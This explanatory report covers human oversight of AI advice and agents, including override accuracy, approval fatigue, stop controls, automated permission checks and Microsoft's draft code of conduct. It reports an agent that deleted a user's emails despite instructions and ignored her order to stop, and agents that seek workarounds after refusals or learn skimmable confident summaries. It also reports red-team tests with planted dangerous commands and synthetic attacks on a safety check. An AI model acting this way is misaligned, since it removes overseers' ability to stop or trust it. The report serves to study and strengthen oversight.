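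Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information in every condition, even when the AI was right and highly certain. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is encouraging, but it does not cover wrong explanations that seemed sound.

People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. This is a problem for designers because the people who most need to check the AI are the least likely to do so.

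The experiment made checking unusually easy because participants had just two short-listed documents and did not need to leave the page. They tried to judge the documents' reliability even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. A working fact-checker would want those names, since a claim about a medicine should be judged differently in a medical journal than in an advertisement.

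The evidence can also make the AI unnecessary. In early trials, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. This change was reasonable for the study, but the original behaviour is relevant to an organisation deciding whether to buy such a tool. If staff can settle a claim by reading two documents, a good search tool may be enough.

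Usefulness ratings also don't show how many wrong verdicts people caught. Finding that out would take a planted-error test with and without the documents.

### Do explanations make overrides fairer?

Reviewers also look to explanations for signs of discrimination. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl that tested whether this makes decisions fairer. An AI predicted from people's biographies whether they were teachers or professors. Participants saw its prediction, with certain words highlighted as an explanation, and decided whether to override it. Some explanations highlighted job-related words, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

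Participants found it suspicious when an explanation highlighted gender, and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction. But those overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the explanations didn't make decisions fairer overall.

A reviewer can't tell which of a model's predictions are wrong just from knowing that it used gender. Suppose the model labels 50 women as teachers and highlights "she" each time, but 10 of them are professors. A reviewer who overrides all 50 predictions corrects 10 errors and introduces 40. To make fairer decisions, the reviewer needs evidence about each woman's job, which the pronoun doesn't provide.

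A reviewer may also make the reverse mistake and assume that the model is fair because only "schools" is highlighted, although the word could appear more often in women's biographies than in men's. A reviewer who sees one biography at a time can't look for such patterns, but a provider can check thousands of predictions before launch and then retrain the model. Explanations may help the provider find the bias, but overriding individual decisions is a poor way to correct it.

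### Can people and AI do better together?

Most of these experiments compare one kind of advice with another. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues instead compared people working with an AI to either one working alone. Mishra and colleagues report that, on average, the combinations performed worse than the better of the person and the AI alone.

Despite this average, AI advice may still have helped people. The LSAT participants who had a language model's explanations outperformed the AI. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators made better decisions with GPT-4's recommendation than without it. A person with AI advice can easily do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, so a company should report both comparisons.

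Mishra and colleagues link the shortfall partly to complacency and automation bias. These can explain the shortfall when the person would do better alone, because following wrong advice makes her decisions worse. But when the AI would do better alone, the shortfall comes from mistaken overrides, as it did with the used cars. Training those participants to distrust the AI more could have worsened their results, unless it also helped them recognise which verdicts were wrong.

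Mishra and colleagues also cite a separate meta-analysis, which found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Because this result is an average, explanations may still help a lot in some tasks, such as the LSAT questions, and do harm in others. But it is unwise to assume, given this average, that an untested explanation will help.

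### When to withhold the advice

Alex Moehring of Purdue University also got disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025). Such results make it unclear whether people should see the AI's advice in every case. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT model meant to identify when an AI assistant is likely to improve a team's accuracy and when it will reduce it.

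Suppose a fact-checking team has 1,000 claims to check. The AI is confident about 600 of them and correct on 95% of those. It is unsure about the other 400 and correct on 60%. Without the AI, the team gets 75% of each group right. When team members see the AI's verdict, they get 88% of the confident group right but only 70% of the unsure group, because its wrong verdicts sometimes mislead them.

| Arrangement | Claims judged correctly |
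|---|---:|
| Team works without AI | 750 |
| Team sees the AI's verdict on every claim | 808 |
| Team sees the verdict only when the AI is confident | 828 |
| AI decides the confident group, team decides the rest alone | 870 |

Hiding the AI's uncertain verdicts gets 20 more claims right and leaves every decision to a person. Letting the AI decide the 600 claims it is confident about gets another 42 right, but nobody reviews those claims before publication. As with the X-rays divided between doctors and AI, a biased model can give wrong verdicts with high confidence.

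The team would have to measure these percentages on old claims, and could test explanations at the same time. If explanations raised accuracy only by making staff agree with the AI more often, the team could still keep them but shouldn't count them as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

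## AI agents: approving and stopping actions during a task

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as email, files or payments. It works through a task in a series of actions, each of which may take effect immediately, whereas a fact-checker judges one verdict at a time and nothing happens until she publishes. A person overseeing an agent may therefore have to refuse a single action, stop the whole task or undo what the agent has already done.

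### A refund in six actions

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an agent to process refunds. For each refund, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks whether the carrier has collected the returned shoes, cancels the two-year guarantee, sends the money and emails the customer. The shop pays about 200 refunds a day, averaging €40.

If the shop made the agent ask permission before every action, an employee would have to answer 1,200 requests a day. At ten seconds each, that would take three hours and 20 minutes, mostly spent approving harmless lookups. If the agent asked only about refunds over €100, of which there might be 20 a day, the employee could spend ten minutes on each in the same time.

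But a single action can look fine even when the task has gone wrong. If the carrier changes its tracking codes one morning, for example, the agent might start to read "label printed" as "collected". By evening it would have paid another 150 customers who still have their shoes, a total of €6,000. No payment would exceed €100, and each would look like an ordinary refund. A daily limit of €10,000 would at least stop the agent before it paid out the full €14,000, and would prompt someone to investigate. The first version of Boeing's MCAS had a similar gap because it limited each movement of the stabilizer but not the total.

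The shop should set such limits in the payment system, because the agent may not follow written instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. If the payment account holds only €10,000, the agent can't pay out more than that.

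### Stopping partway through

Rejecting one action doesn't stop an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. That is often useful, but a manager who realises that the tracking data are wrong needs to stop the whole task.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. If the manager presses stop after the agent has cancelled a customer's guarantee but before it has sent the money, the customer has neither the guarantee nor the money. If the agent has sent the money but not yet recorded the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Stopping an agent that is handling 30 refunds at once could leave all 30 unfinished at different stages.

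The shop can prevent most of this by having the agent cancel the guarantee last, log each completed step and give every payment a reference number that the payment system accepts only once. It could also offer one stop that lets the agent finish the refunds it has started, which suits a software update, and another that halts everything at once, which suits the tracking fault.

Undoing completed actions is harder. The shop can restore a guarantee in seconds, but it can only ask 150 customers to send back €40, and some will have spent it or won't answer. If the shop held every payment for two hours, a manager could cancel recent ones, and a customer who has already waited a week would hardly notice the delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

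### How closely people read the requests

The best figures come from software developers, who use agents to write code and run commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Like any override rate, this is weak evidence on its own, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do disagree with it when they have something substantial to read.

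Anthropic also commissioned a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a planted command that was clearly dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who click quickly also reach 50 requests sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most manual approvals in its own product with an automated check. Still, even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would miss about 59% of them.

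*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent evidence, from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. These figures are self-reported, and people who approve actions out of habit may not know how often they do it.

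Experience seems to change how people supervise AI agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. If someone is watching the task, interrupting it may be a better use of their attention than approving each step.

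Poorly written approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do, for instance because it named a script but not its effect on the user's files. The shoe shop's employee would find "run payment for order 48213" just as unhelpful, but could spot the mistake if the request were "Pay €140 to a customer whose parcel the carrier has never scanned".

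### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem grows with time. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and people keep up that knowledge by doing the task. Once the agent does it, they get less practice and are least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. In the paper's words, "Oversight degrades the overseer". Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983.

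They also worry about a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and agents trained on those approvals learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no new data, and the evidence it cites for lost skill is indirect:

- A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies found signs of lost skill after they had worked with AI. It was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and the doctors were examining patients with AI's help, not supervising an agent.
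- A study of essay writing found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who used a language model. This describes what happens while people have help. It doesn't establish that they would later miss an error.
- In interviews and personal accounts, developers report feeling distant from the code they review. These come from the right setting, but a feeling of distance isn't a measured loss of ability.

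This evidence includes no comparison of how well people catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising one, so it doesn't establish that they lose the skill. The evidence for fatigue is stronger, because Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. The difference matters to employers because breaks can relieve fatigue but can't restore a lost skill.

The shoe shop could test for skill loss. Half of its refund staff would handle 20 requests a week by hand while the other half only supervised, and after six months both groups would be tested on the same planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular work without AI as a remedy, along with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and reviewers who don't benefit from approving. These remedies cost little enough that the shop could try them before the evidence is in.

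### Recruiters who got better advice

Dell'Acqua measured effort directly in an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability, which he could check against test scores. Each recruiter judged 44 applications. He randomly gave some recruiters an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75% of the time, and told them which they had. Other groups got a near-perfect AI or none.

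| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI clearly put in less time. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker, because the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. They did worse on a second measure, which also counted how confident they were, but that result was borderline statistically significant.

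In Dell'Acqua's study, the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time without a recruiter, so the recruiters supervising it lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. They rejected about a quarter of its advice after only a brief look at each application, which is a poor way to find mistakes. Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get the best joint performance from a lower-quality AI, but his figures suggest instead that a company should test its reviewers again when it upgrades its agent, because they may check the new one less carefully and still overrule it when it is right.

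### Output doubled, and the reversal rate stayed flat

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that more bad work was getting through at a software company with 802 developers, even though reviewers may have been paying less attention. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and ten months later they had come close. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did fixes made after changes entered the shared code.

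This is real evidence against the more pessimistic predictions because it comes from more than two years of ordinary work, not an hour-long experiment. But when output doubles and the reversal rate stays flat, the number of reversals doubles too. If developers reverse 2% of changes, they reverse 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000.

Developers also reverse a change only after somebody notices the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The shoe shop's equivalent, the number of refunds it later reclaims, would stay low after the tracking fault because customers who receive €40 by mistake rarely complain.

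Reversals also do not capture harm that never appears in the code, such as an agent reading a file of passwords while it works. They do not show whether anyone at the company still understands the software well enough to repair it in an emergency.

Human review is declining more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes that did show a trace was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

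### Three ways to divide the approvals

Yan's experiment compared three arrangements for supervising a simulated assistant. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised it through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group of users approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated check allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so in practice most of them were asked to approve only risky actions.

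| | Every action | Risky actions, by the user's rules | Automated check, then the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 40% | 54% |

Seeing fewer approval requests didn't make people more careful with the ones that remained. The automated check referred every unrequested action to users, who still approved 46% of them. Users who had set their own rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that.

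The ranking is uncertain. The difference between the rules and the automated check wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Some unrequested actions were also welcome, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Approving every action ranked first, but people who read 18 requests carefully may not read 1,200 as carefully.

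Anthropic's automated check relies less on the user because it blocks risky actions itself. The agent then usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, agrees that it is better than constant approval requests but notes that it would still have let 11% through.

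A human reviewer would have been a poor backup, since the testers had caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. A better second barrier is a fixed limit, such as the shop's cap on daily payments or Anthropic's rule that the check must never approve sending secrets to outsiders. A buyer would also need to know how often the check blocks harmless commands, a figure that Anthropic leaves out of its comparison with the testers.

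It makes sense for the shoe shop to combine automated checks with human approval. Lookups and small refunds can go through an automated check, with a daily cap and a two-hour hold on payments. An employee should approve the 20 large refunds, because she has time to read them. Anthropic gives similar advice, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What developers promise before release

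On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

The rule is necessary because a stop control is worthless if the software resists it. But a code of conduct only states how a company wants its models to behave, and customers need evidence that the models behave that way. Microsoft could publish how often a model kept going after it received a stop command partway through realistic tasks. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which matters for an agent that thousands of companies use.

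Microsoft also says AI needs oversight throughout a product's life rather than a single review before release, according to IT Brief UK. One tool it promotes, RAMPART, turns weaknesses that testers find into tests that developers can repeat. Repeating the tests is useful for agents because a model update can bring back an old fault.

Anthropic also reports that its automated check missed 12% of synthetic attacks run by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

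Neither company can test the shoe shop's own refund process, because only the shop knows that its agent cancels the guarantee before it sends the money. Before launch, the shop's staff should press stop after each of the six actions and check what the customer is left with.
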